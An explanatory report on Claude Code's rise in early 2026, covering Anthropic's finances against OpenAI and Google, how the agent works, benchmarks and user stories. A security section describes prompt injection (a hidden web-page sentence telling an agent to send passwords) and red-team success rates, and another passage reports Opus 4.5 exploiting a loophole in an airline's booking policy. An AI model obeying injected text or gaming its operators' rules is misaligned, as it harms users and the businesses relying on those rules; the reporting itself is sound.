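# Claude Code's viral moment and Anthropic's standing against OpenAI and Google in early 2026

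## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the end of 2025

Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code from instructions in ordinary language. Anthropic, an AI company based in San Francisco, first released it in February 2025. From the 2025 holidays through January 2026, people in technology talked about it more than any other AI product, and commentators began to ask whether Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. The question was surprising because at the end of 2025 OpenAI had far more users, Google had far more money, and Anthropic was a smaller company that sold mostly to businesses and programmers.

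### What the companies sell, and how they count it

All three companies train large language models, which take in text and produce text. A product is what a customer opens and uses, and it runs on a model. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, is a model, while Claude Code and the Claude chat app are products that run on it. Google uses the name Gemini for both a model and a product. A product can improve a great deal in one day when the company switches it to a better model. Claude Code was nine months old when Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

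An agent is a product that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps. When asked why a website's login page fails, a chatbot replies with a suggestion, while an agent opens the files, finds the faulty line, changes it, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. OpenAI's competing coding agent is Codex, and Google's is Gemini CLI.

Companies charge for the use of a model by the token, a small piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gave a price of $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $25 per million that it writes. A question with a 20,000-token document attached and a 1,000-token answer would cost 12.5 cents. Agents use far more tokens because each step resends the earlier work to the model. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens of code and notes at each of 40 steps reads 4 million in total, which would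 cost $20 at that price. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, lists a discounted price of 50 cents per million tokens for text that the system has already stored, which would cut the $20 to about $2.

Customers can pay in two ways. Through an API, which lets a customer's own software call the model, the company charges for each token. A bank that builds a tool to summarise contracts therefore pays for every contract. Subscribers pay a flat fee, perhaps $20 a month, to use the app or the agent up to a usage limit. Anthropic sold Opus 4.5 both ways from the first day. The difference affects profit because API revenue rises with use, while a subscriber who uses the model more costs the company more for the same fee.

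Run-rate revenue, the figure that AI companies publish most often, is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in November 2025. In *Anthropic acquires Bun*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) explained that this meant monthly revenue that would add up to $1 billion over a year. Claude Code was therefore bringing in about $83 million a month and had not actually earned $1 billion.

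A fast-growing company's annualised revenue can be much higher than its revenue for the whole year. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion (Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Its revenue for the whole year was $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $5 billion in August and $7 billion in October, by Willison's tally, and to $9 billion at the end of the year, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, so its revenue for the whole year must have been well below $9 billion.

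Even run-rates are not directly comparable across companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI sell some of their models through the cloud services of larger firms, which keep a share. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model this way and the cloud firm keeps $20. The model's developer would report $100 in revenue if it counts gross and $80 if it counts net. Anthropic is understood to count some of these sales gross and OpenAI to count certain of them net, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, by an amount that outsiders could not work out at the time.

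### OpenAI's audience

OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in late 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). No other AI company had a consumer audience of that size.

Very few of those people paid. About 35 million had a subscription in July 2025, according to a Reuters story carried in LexisNexis' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030*. The share is usually given as 5%, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why I Deleted ChatGPT After Three Years* gets that figure by dividing the 35 million by the 800 million. The exact result is 4.4%, and the two numbers come from different months. The share did not change much afterwards. According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*, OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, which puts the share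 between 5% and 6%.

Those subscribers still provided most of OpenAI's revenue. The company expected nearly $10 billion from ChatGPT in 2025, roughly three quarters of the $13 billion it took in. It also sells workplace subscriptions and API access. Stan reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion. Free users account for part of that spending, because each question they ask uses computing power and brings in no revenue.

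On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start testing ads in the United States for free users and subscribers to Go, its $8-a-month plan (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). More expensive plans would remain ad-free.

OpenAI served businesses as well as consumers. By its own count, it had 1 million paying business customers, compared with Anthropic's 330,000, according to *How Anthropic’s safety first approach won over big business* (Kahn, 2025).

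### Google's revival and the "code red"

Google does not need Gemini to break even. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $113.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025, of which $82.28 billion came from advertising, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Revenue Topped $60B In 2025, Ad Spend Rose 9%*. 9to5Google reported net income of $34.46 billion for the quarter. That profit would have covered everything OpenAI spent in a year. Google also sells Gemini subscriptions and API access and rents out computing through its cloud business, but it could afford to keep the Gemini app free of ads while OpenAI was preparing to introduce them. An analyst in IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* suggested that Google hoped this would draw users away from ChatGPT.

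Google's other advantage is reach. On 18 November 2025 it released Gemini 3 Pro, which *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) presented as the company's most intelligent model. Google added it to Search the same day, which Pichai, the chief executive, described as a first for a Gemini model. The Gemini app then had more than 650 million monthly users, and about 750 million by the end of the year. ChatGPT had 800 million, but its lead was larger than these figures suggest because OpenAI was counting weekly users. Someone who opens an app once in October is included in that month's figure but in only one of the weekly figures.

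OpenAI still took the threat seriously. On Monday 1 December its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had done the same over ChatGPT three years earlier, as Goldman recalls. Altman wanted more people working on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). He also promised a new reasoning model within about a week. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing The Information, reports that he asked staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous AI agents, to free up people for ChatGPT.

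Altman was concerned mainly with Google and the chatbot, and he listed agents among the projects that could wait. About a month later, an agent from Anthropic had the whole industry talking. Still, it is hard to say that the memo set OpenAI back much in coding. The press accounts do not name Codex among the delayed projects, and OpenAI had released a new coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, only about two weeks before the memo. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, saw Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's attempt to win back the lead in coding from that model and from Gemini 3.

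### Anthropic, the business supplier

Anthropic, founded in 2021, is run by the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. It relied on companies that paid for its models through the API, staff subscriptions, and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It had neither an audience like ChatGPT's nor a parent company's profits to draw on. By mid-2026 business customers supplied more than 80% of its revenue, according to MediaPost. The pattern was already clear in December 2025, when Kahn described Anthropic as the supplier that large companies seemed to prefer. He attributed this to Claude's coding ability and to the company's emphasis on safety, which reassured corporate buyers. Some estimates already put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in sales to businesses, though OpenAI disputed them.

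Anthropic's position had weak points. In 2025 VentureBeat drew attention to how much of its revenue came from two customers. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus, made public in September 2026, showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. A loss of $42 billion was also widely quoted, including in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge, and the rest agrees with the operating loss.

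Anthropic also depended on Google, one of its main rivals. Google had made major financial commitments to Anthropic, which trained and ran Claude partly on Google's chips. Google therefore benefited to some degree when Anthropic did well.

Dario Amodei said in an interview for a December 2025 cover story, later quoted by Fortune (2026), that it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. Fortune put Anthropic's valuation at that point at $183 billion.

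### Why programmers are good customers

Rough estimates of revenue per user explain the confidence that user numbers do not. If 5 in every 100 ChatGPT users pay $20 a month, the average user brings in $1 a month. OpenAI's own forecast of $10 billion, divided among 800 million users, gives a similar figure of about $12 a year each. Plans for Claude Code and Codex started at about $20 a month, but serious users needed more than that, according to CTech's *The war for the developer’s keyboard*, and the advanced plans cost $200 a month. One programmer on an advanced plan brings in as much revenue as 200 average ChatGPT users.

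Heavy users exhaust even the $200 plan and switch to paying by the token. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told CTech that the bill "can quietly reach thousands of dollars per developer". Employers may accept such bills more readily than individuals would, because they can weigh them against a programmer's salary. Programmers also bring their tools to work. CTech's sources said developers were pressing their companies to adopt Claude Code and Codex, and that start-ups were moving first and large firms were following.

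High revenue per customer does not guarantee a profit. Anthropic lost billions that year, so VentureBeat's description of software development as AI's "first truly profitable use case beyond chatbots" is too strong if it means that the sellers were making money. Flat subscriptions are risky for the seller when enthusiasts run agents all day, which is why usage limits exist. The Algorithmic Bridge maintained that OpenAI lost money even on subscribers who paid $200. Still, customers were willing to pay a good deal for more usage. Later in 2026, Willison argued in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that coding agents had given both companies a product that customers would pay for at a price that made business sense, which ChatGPT had not done despite its huge popularity.

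### Timeline, November 2025 to February 2026

- 24 November 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5.
- 1 December: Altman declares a "code red" at OpenAI.
- 2 December: Anthropic announces that it is buying Bun, whose software for running JavaScript programs Claude Code relies on.
- 11 December: OpenAI releases GPT-5.2.
- 25 December: Anthropic doubles the usage limits of individual paying subscribers until the end of the year.
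- Early January 2026: Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, praises Claude Code in a post that spreads widely.
- 7 January: News breaks that Anthropic has a term sheet, a preliminary agreement with investors, to raise $10 billion.
- 12 January: Anthropic launches Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who do not program.
- 16 January: OpenAI announces its test of advertising in ChatGPT.
- 18 January: OpenAI publishes its annualised revenue for 2025, more than $20 billion.
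- 2 February: OpenAI launches a desktop app for Codex.
- 3 February: Shares in software and data companies lose $285 billion in value after Anthropic adds legal tools to Cowork, by the count in Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026).
- 4 February: Alphabet reports its results for the last quarter of 2025.
- 5 February: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day (Axios lists the Anthropic launch under 6 February).
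- 8 February: OpenAI advertises Codex during the Super Bowl.
- 12 February: Anthropic (2026) announces that it has raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion including the new money.

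## How Claude Code works and what Opus 4.5 changed

Claude Code consists of a language model, which runs on remote servers, and an ordinary program on the user's computer. The model can only read and write text. To see a file or run a test, it writes a request in a fixed format, and the program carries it out and sends back the result as text. Anthropic calls the program a harness. People who copy an error message into a chatbot, paste the suggested fix into a file and run the file again are doing by hand what the harness does automatically.

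### The loop

A session begins when the user types a request, usually in the terminal, a window for typed commands. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools for searching for, reading and editing files, running commands and looking things up on the web. The model replies with either a tool request or a final answer. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back for another reply. The loop stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*.

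Nobody sets the order of the steps in advance. A question about how some code works may need only a few searches, while a bug fix usually takes several rounds of edits and tests. For larger jobs, the user can switch on Plan Mode, in which the model explores the code and proposes a plan without changing any files. Anthropic changed this mode when it released Opus 4.5, so the model now asks the user questions first, then writes its plan to a file the user can correct before work starts.

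An agent that runs commands on someone's computer can do damage, so the harness sometimes stops to ask permission. In August 2025 Anthropic promised on its product page, *Your code’s new collaborator*, that the tool would never modify files without explicit approval. Users can choose to allow all edits or to approve harmless commands in advance, such as the one that runs the tests. They can also press Escape to stop the agent at any time. By November 2026 Anthropic had switched the default to a more permissive mode, in which a separate classifier checks most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user.

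### A small task from request to result

Suppose a programmer maintains a hotel's booking site, and 2 of its 48 tests have started to fail. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks that the result is correct. The programmer opens the terminal in the project's folder and types "fix the failing tests", an example request from Anthropic's guide.

1. The model asks to run the tests. The harness gets the programmer's permission and runs them. One test expected a stay from 30 January to 2 February to last 3 nights and got −28. The other expected a bill of $240 for that stay, at $80 a night, and got −$2,240.
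2. The model searches for the function that counts nights and finds it in a file of date calculations.
3. It reads the file. The function takes the day of the month on departure and subtracts the day of the month on arrival. That gives 2 − 30, so it works only when both days fall in the same month.
4. The model proposes an edit that subtracts the full dates. The harness shows the old line in red and the new one in green, and the programmer approves.
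5. The model runs the tests again. Now 47 pass, but the bill is still wrong.
6. It searches for the same subtraction elsewhere and finds a second copy in the billing file. It proposes replacing the copy with a call to the repaired function, and the programmer approves again.
7. All 48 tests pass. The model replies with a short account of the fault and the two changes. The reply contains no request for a tool, so the loop ends.

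The programmer typed four words and approved a few actions. A chatbot could have suggested the first edit, but the programmer would have had to run the tests and report back that the bill was still wrong.

The user still has to check the result. If the hotel charges more at weekends and no test covers weekends, 48 passing tests don't show whether weekend bills are correct. Anthropic makes the same point in *Loop engineering* with the example of adding a "like" button to a website. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back what it judges to be a working button, which the user then has to try.

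### Standing instructions

Each session starts without a record of earlier conversations. To avoid explaining the project again, the user can keep a text file called CLAUDE.md in the project's folder, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The file might include the command that runs the tests, the team's naming rules, and a warning not to change the payments folder.

The file also helps within a long session. Opus 4.5 can take in 200,000 tokens at once, and an agent that reads many files soon fills that space. The harness then replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early on. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md. The model reads these rules as text and usually follows them, but a user who must be certain that the agent never runs a particular command needs a permission rule, which the harness enforces.

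### Working on the user's own computer

In the spring of 2025, Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview with the people behind the tool, distinguished command-line agents such as Claude Code and Codex from "teammate" agents such as Devin. A user gives a teammate agent a task and later gets back a complete set of changes, "with mixed results". These agents generally work in the cloud on a copy of the code. They do not have the programmer's half-finished changes, local test database, or logged-in programs.

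When Claude Code runs locally, it can read everything in the project's folder, and other files with permission, and it can run any command that the user could run. *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* (2026), Dan Shipper's podcast interview with Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, and its product lead, Cat Wu, explains its success with the line "Everything you can do, Claude Code can do." Anthropic did not need to build a special connection to each program, because programmers' tools already accept typed commands. The same access is useful outside programming, such as for sorting a folder of invoices, and Anthropic later built Cowork for people who wanted that without a terminal.

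This convenience brings risk, because a local agent works next to the user's private files, while a cloud agent's mistakes usually damage only a copy. Local access also wasn't unique to Anthropic. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ran in the terminal too, and by November 2025 Claude Code could run remote sessions alongside local ones. Local access helps explain why people who had known only chatbots found Claude Code so striking, but not why they would choose it over Codex.

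### From prototype to product

Anthropic published its own history of the tool, *The Making of Claude Code*, on 7 July 2026. According to 凤凰网's Chinese retelling, *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026), researcher Dawn Drain joined the company in 2021 and began teaching Claude to program. In 2022 Anthropic built a coding assistant that suggested changes inside a code editor but could not search through a project or run tests. Researchers then gave their models a command line and a search tool. Drain spent what she called an embarrassingly long time teaching Claude to write diffs, which show programmers deleted lines in red and added lines in green.

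This work produced an internal tool called clide, which was slow and needed long, obscure commands. Cherny had just written a small change by hand when a colleague, Adam Wolff, told him he should have used clide. Cherny gave it the description of the problem, and it wrote the whole change, five to ten lines, which he had never seen a tool do.

In September 2024 Cherny joined Labs, Anthropic's experimental group. He planned to make a modest code checker, but Ben Mann, the co-founder who had set up Labs, urged him to try something bigger. Cherny built a prototype called Claude CLI in about two days. When he asked it what music he was listening to, it took a screenshot of his music app and read the title. His post about it on the company's Slack got two or three likes. The next day he found a colleague, Robert Boyce, using the prototype to write code.

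More engineers soon followed. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked Cherny whether he was forcing people to use the tool. The project got formal approval in December 2024, and six or seven people prepared it for release in a two-week sprint. Anthropic released it as Claude Code in February 2025.

Early testers liked the idea but found many bugs. Inside Anthropic, Tristan Hume, who worked on making software run faster, found that the tool could handle only a narrow range of his tasks. The team had expected such limits. Mann advised building a product that works 20% or 30% of the time with the current model, because the next model might raise that to 80% and the one after to more than 90%. According to 凤凰网, the Claude 4 models of May 2025 brought the first large improvement. Opus 4.5 arrived six months later.

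### What users noticed in Opus 4.5

Cherny described the difference in a post that Willison (2025) quoted on 27 December. A year earlier, Cherny wrote, Claude had worked "for seconds or minutes at a time" and had struggled to punctuate terminal commands correctly. He said that in the previous thirty days he had completed 259 pull requests (sets of changes submitted to shared code), almost nine a day, and that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line. The changes added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, so much of the work must have been rewriting or replacing existing code.

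Cherny runs the product and knows it better than almost anyone, so his output is a poor guide to what an ordinary programmer could achieve. But other people dated the change to the same weeks. In *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, a podcast interview by the start-up investor Y Combinator, one speaker recalls many friends saying at the end of November that "something changed".

Claude Code could handle longer tasks with Opus 4.5. One customer quoted in Anthropic's launch announcement reported consistent performance in 30-minute autonomous coding sessions. Another reported 50% to 75% fewer errors in tool use and in the automatic checks that code has to pass. A reduction of that size matters more as a task gets longer. If an agent gets each step of a 40-step task right 95% of the time, it will finish without a mistake about 13% of the time. If the error rate per step falls from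 5% to 2%, that rises to about 45%. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, so these figures exaggerate how often a task fails, but they show how a moderate improvement in the model could feel sudden to someone using the agent.

Because the agent made fewer mistakes, users could also supervise it less. A programmer who can leave an agent alone for half an hour, instead of correcting it every two minutes, can attend a meeting or start a second agent on another problem. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Anthropic's desktop app began letting users run several Claude Code sessions side by side.

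Users could also write shorter instructions. Anthropic's testers said that Opus 4.5 handled ambiguity "without hand-holding" and could find the cause of a bug involving several systems. With earlier models, a user might have had to name the files to change and list the steps in order. The trend continued with Opus 5, for which Anthropic removed more than 80% of the built-in instructions that Claude Code sends to the model. In some tests the model did better without them, according to 虎嗅网's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026).

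A model that finds its own way to a goal may choose one that its instructions were meant to rule out. In a simulated customer service test, Opus 4.5 had to apply an airline's rule against changing basic economy bookings. Passengers could upgrade to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, so the model offered to upgrade the booking and then change it. Anthropic's launch announcement called this solution "insightful (and legitimate)". But Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model described it as exploiting a loophole against the apparent intent of the policy, and advised businesses to write their policies precisely. More explicit wording stopped the behaviour.

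Most of this testimony comes from Anthropic's staff and from customers whose praise Anthropic chose to publish. But the system card also reports that Anthropic surveyed 18 of its heaviest Claude Code users, and none thought Opus 4.5 could fully replace a junior researcher or engineer working remotely. The company expected the model to lose its way over several weeks of work, and to investigate and collaborate less well than a junior colleague. Half an hour of independent work was a big advance on a few minutes, but still a small part of a programmer's job.

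### The test scores

Opus 4.5 led by a small margin on the standard tests of the time. The scores in the table come from the system card, except for the last row, which comes from *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*.

| Test | What it measures | Opus 4.5 | OpenAI | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 80.9% | 77.9% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | 76.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks in the terminal | 59.3% | 58.1% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | 54.2% |
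| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 87.0% | 88.1% (GPT-5.1) | 91.9% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Weighted average of 10 tests | 70 | 70 (GPT-5.1) | 73 |

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects that human engineers have confirmed are solvable. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and its fix must pass the project's tests. Opus 4.5 solved about 405 of the 500 (80.9%), averaged over five runs, compared with about 390 for OpenAI's best coding model and 381 for Gemini 3 Pro. A different selection of 500 problems could easily have moved any of these scores by a couple of percentage points. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, and 80.6% with it.

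The lead on Terminal-Bench was even more fragile. Opus 4.5 scored 59.3% with up to 128,000 thinking tokens. With a limit of 64,000, which Anthropic used for most of its other tests, it scored 57.8%, slightly below OpenAI's model. OpenAI had also run its model in its own harness, so the difference in scores partly reflected the harnesses. Anthropic could not reproduce OpenAI's result because it did not have public access to the model.

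The index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, covers much more than programming, and Opus 4.5 tied with GPT-5.1 for second place on it. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher on the science questions in the table. However, *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 came first, with 44%, when Artificial Analysis ran a harder set of terminal tasks itself. These results suggest that Google had the strongest general model and that Anthropic had the strongest coding model by a narrow margin. Later models have beaten all of these scores.

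People were impressed by Opus 4.5's long stretches of work on vaguely described problems, whereas SWE-bench consists of separate, clearly defined ones. This helps explain why a lead of three percentage points on the benchmark seems too small to account for the excitement that followed. Willison had complained on the day of the release that new models were becoming hard to evaluate. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.5 had beaten every human candidate on a two-hour exam it gives to job applicants, though the company noted that the exam does not measure collaboration, communication or the instincts that come with experience.

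### Hidden instructions, lost files and unsafe code

The access that makes an agent useful also lets attackers exploit it. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to read a web page about some software, and someone has hidden a sentence on the page telling any AI system to send the user's passwords to a certain address. The model receives the page and the user's request as text in the same conversation, so it may mistake the hidden sentence for a legitimate instruction. This attack, called prompt injection, can affect every agent that reads the page, and the danger is greatest when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

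Opus 4.5 resisted these attacks far better than its predecessors. Anthropic tested it on coding tasks with a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that adapts its attacks based on what has worked. A single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, compared with 17.7% for Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier. When the attacker had 200 attempts to refine the attack, the rates rose to 10% and 70%. These tests did not include the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to some products. The company said Opus 4.5 was harder to trick than any other leading model, but wrote that it was not claiming "the problem is solved" and that determined attackers would do better with more time.

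Permission requests offer some protection, since the user can refuse a suspicious command. But people who leave an agent to work alone for half an hour have to approve many actions in advance, so the longer sessions that Opus 4.5 made practical also weakened this check. Anthropic added another barrier for Cowork by running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the rest of the user's system, Fortune reported in January 2026. By August 2026, Cherny said Anthropic could hardly reproduce a working attack against Opus 5. According to 虎嗅网, he credited the model's training, a detector for injected instructions and the classifier that reviews the agent's actions. This is the company's account of its own tests, but it suggests the problem had become much more manageable since the winter.

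Some users also try to misuse Claude Code. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 Claude Code's tools and tested it on 49 malicious requests, such as requests to write malware, repeating each one ten times. The model refused 78% of the time. With additional instructions and a reminder to check whether files were malicious, it refused 97% of the time, and Anthropic said it would use both measures in Claude Code.

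An agent that can run its user's commands can also delete the user's files by accident. Anthropic added protection against deletion after one user lost files this way, a feature Cherny described to Fortune as "quite innovative". Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the changes. These copies can't reverse actions outside the computer, such as changes to an online database or a live website, and for those Anthropic points users to the permission settings.

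Even when the agent works as intended, the code it writes may be unsafe. A booking form can pass all its tests and still let a stranger read the hotel's customer records. Sonar, a company that sells software for checking code, compared code from several models and found that GPT-5.2's had less than half as many of the most serious vulnerabilities as Opus 4.5's. GPT-5.2 was available by the holidays, so programmers had an alternative that did better on this measure. SWE-bench Verified would not show this difference, because its tests check only whether a fix works. One customer in Anthropic's launch announcement reported that Opus 4.5 caught more problems when reviewing code, so programmers could use it to look for weaknesses in its own work, though they had to request the review.

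## How Claude Code spread over the holidays and through January

Opus 4.5 had been out for a month before Claude Code dominated conversation in the technology industry. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained the surge in interest in Axios' *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* (7 January 2026). She said the models had become noticeably better, but the catalyst was the winter holiday, when people had spare time to set up Claude Code and experiment.

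### The holiday week

From 25 to 31 December, Anthropic doubled both the five-hour and weekly usage limits for individual Pro and Max subscribers, according to its *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025). It also reset everyone's weekly usage at the start. People who subscribed during the week got the same deal, but corporate Team and Enterprise accounts did not. A hobbyist who usually reached the limit after an hour and a half of heavy use could now continue for about three hours.

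Anthropic's offer doesn't explain why people talked about Claude Code more than Codex, because OpenAI had also doubled Codex's limits until 1 January. Geo News' *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday* described Anthropic as copying OpenAI.

Word spread mainly through posts on X. On 26 December Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Karpathy, who had coined the term "vibe coding" for programming by describing what you want in plain language, compared the new tools to an alien device that had arrived without a manual. Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding* quoted that passage as praise for Claude Code, but in January Karpathy credited both Claude and Codex with crossing a threshold in December, The Decoder reported. In a February post reproduced on Willison's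 blog (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Also on 26 December, the political writer Matt Yglesias told his readers that friends had urged him to try Claude Code, which he had ignored because he wasn't a programmer. Lee (2026), in *How shifting risk to users makes Claude Code more powerful*, recounts that Yglesias downloaded the General Social Survey, a large collection of data on Americans' attitudes, and put it in a folder with Claude Code. When he asked a question in English, the agent wrote a short program in R, a language for statistics, and ran it on the data to get an answer. His readers could try the same thing with a $20 subscription.

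Some people found it hard to stop using Claude Code. Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of the web-hosting company Vercel, spent ten hours a day of his vacation building software with it. He compared each run to playing a Las Vegas slot machine, according to *Claude Is Taking the AI World by Storm*, a Wall Street Journal article of 17 January (Olson, 2026).

### Jaana Dogan's post

The best-known story of the period came from Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google who works on the Gemini API. On 3 January she wrote on X that her team had been trying to build "distributed agent orchestrators" since the previous year. She had described the problem to Claude Code, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". The post had 5.4 million views within hours, according to PPC Land.

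An agent orchestrator is software that coordinates several AI agents. If ten agents are updating ten parts of a large program, the orchestrator hands out the work, passes results between agents, and restarts a job when an agent crashes. "Distributed" means the system runs across many machines, any of which may fail. Engineers can choose among several reasonable designs, each with tradeoffs. For example, one central coordinator might assign every job, or the agents might take jobs from a shared list.

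Dogan's request was three paragraphs long. In replies that Willison (2026) collected, she explained that she could not give Claude Code any of Google's confidential details, so she asked for a simplified system that drew on existing ideas. After about an hour she had a system that she considered comparable to her team's work, though she said it was imperfect and she was still improving it. The design surprised her most, because she had not told Claude Code which architecture to use and it chose the one she had come to think was best.

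Her team had not spent the year writing one program. On 4 January she clarified that Google had built several versions, each with its own trade-offs, and that none had clearly won. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026) added this clarification to its story. Once engineers know which ideas have survived, she wrote, a coding agent can produce "a decent toy version" in about an hour. Hers was not fit for production, but it was a useful starting point. (PPC Land dates the team's work to 2024 in one passage, but "last year" in a post from January 2026 means 2025.)

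Google's engineers had spent the year finding out which design worked. Claude Code took an hour to build a small version of a design that Dogan already understood. PPC Land reported that another engineer, Gene Sobolev, had rebuilt a system in hours that had originally taken him three years, but he said he could do this only because of those three years of experience. A new idea had taken him months to understand.

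Paul Graham, the co-founder of Y Combinator, instead thought AI could cut through bureaucracy, because an agent will produce a first version while a large organisation is still arguing. Dogan agreed that red tape slowed engineers down. But she pointed out that it is hard to build infrastructure that suits many uses at a large company, which her weekend project didn't have to do.

The episode is good evidence that Claude Code could turn a short description into a useful prototype and make some sound design decisions without help. An expert in the field judged the result, and she had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But it was one prototype, and she did not report giving the same request to Codex or Gemini. Her replies suggest she thought Google was behind. When a user asked when Gemini would reach this level, she answered that Google was working hard on both the models and the harness.

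Three weeks later, Nolan (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* that a Google engineer said the tool had recreated a year's worth of work in an hour. The article left out the clarification that the result was a toy version.

### Tax returns, text messages and tomato plants

By the time Axios covered Claude Code on 7 January, people were using it for much more than software development. A Transformer writer with no coding experience argued that an agent that can write and run code can do almost any task done through software. Over two weeks, Claude Code drafted the writer's tax filing from bank statements and invoices. It also checked a calendar against a theatre's website and booked tickets for a suitable date, using an extension that let it control the browser.

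The Atlantic's *Move Over, ChatGPT* (2026) collected more examples in mid-January:

- Alex Lieberman, a co-founder of the media company Morning Brew, made a web app that analysed nearly a million of his text messages and listed the people he had stopped replying to.
- Annika Lewis, who runs a crypto foundation and calls herself "fairly nontechnical", built a tool that scans her fridge and suggests recipes.
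- Sara Du, the founder of an AI start-up, had Claude Code find the property links she had texted over the past month and put them in a table.
- Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, gave it the raw data from an old paper of his on voting by mail. In about an hour it reproduced his findings and wrote a full research paper.

Hall's example is the most informative because a doctoral student at UCLA audited the paper. The student and Hall concluded that Claude Code had made only a few minor errors, of the kind a person might make. Hall still did not consider the tool a substitute for a political scientist. In most of the other stories, the only person who judged how well the tool had worked was the user who had enjoyed it.

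The evidence was also narrower than the number of articles suggests. Olson quoted Cherny on a user who had pointed a webcam at some tomato plants, and Fortune mentioned the same plants a week later. The recovery of wedding photos from a damaged hard drive appeared both in Olson's article and in a post by Cherny about unexpected uses, which gu-log's *Claude Code Went from Writing Python to Baking Pizza* (2026) reproduced. Some of the journalists were themselves enthusiastic users. The Atlantic's writer reached the usage limit twice on the first evening. Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, which described five useful things built with the tool, disclosed that its author's boyfriend worked at Anthropic.

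These early users were not typical of the public. The Atlantic's writer thought Claude Code had not yet caught on outside Silicon Valley, partly because setup was intimidating. Transformer's writer expected the terminal to keep both Claude Code and Codex out of the mainstream in their existing form. Even people who got past the terminal had frustrations. Kelsey Piper, a writer cited by The Atlantic, said Claude Code felt like a tireless magical genius 99% of the time and like a puppy that had peed on the couch the other 1%.

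### Cowork

On 12 January Anthropic launched Cowork, which gives Claude the same kind of access to files as Claude Code, but through an ordinary desktop app instead of a terminal. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) traced the idea to how customers used Claude Code. The company had expected developers to use it for coding, but they "quickly" began using it for almost everything else. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Simon Willison, who had made a similar point for some time, called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool.

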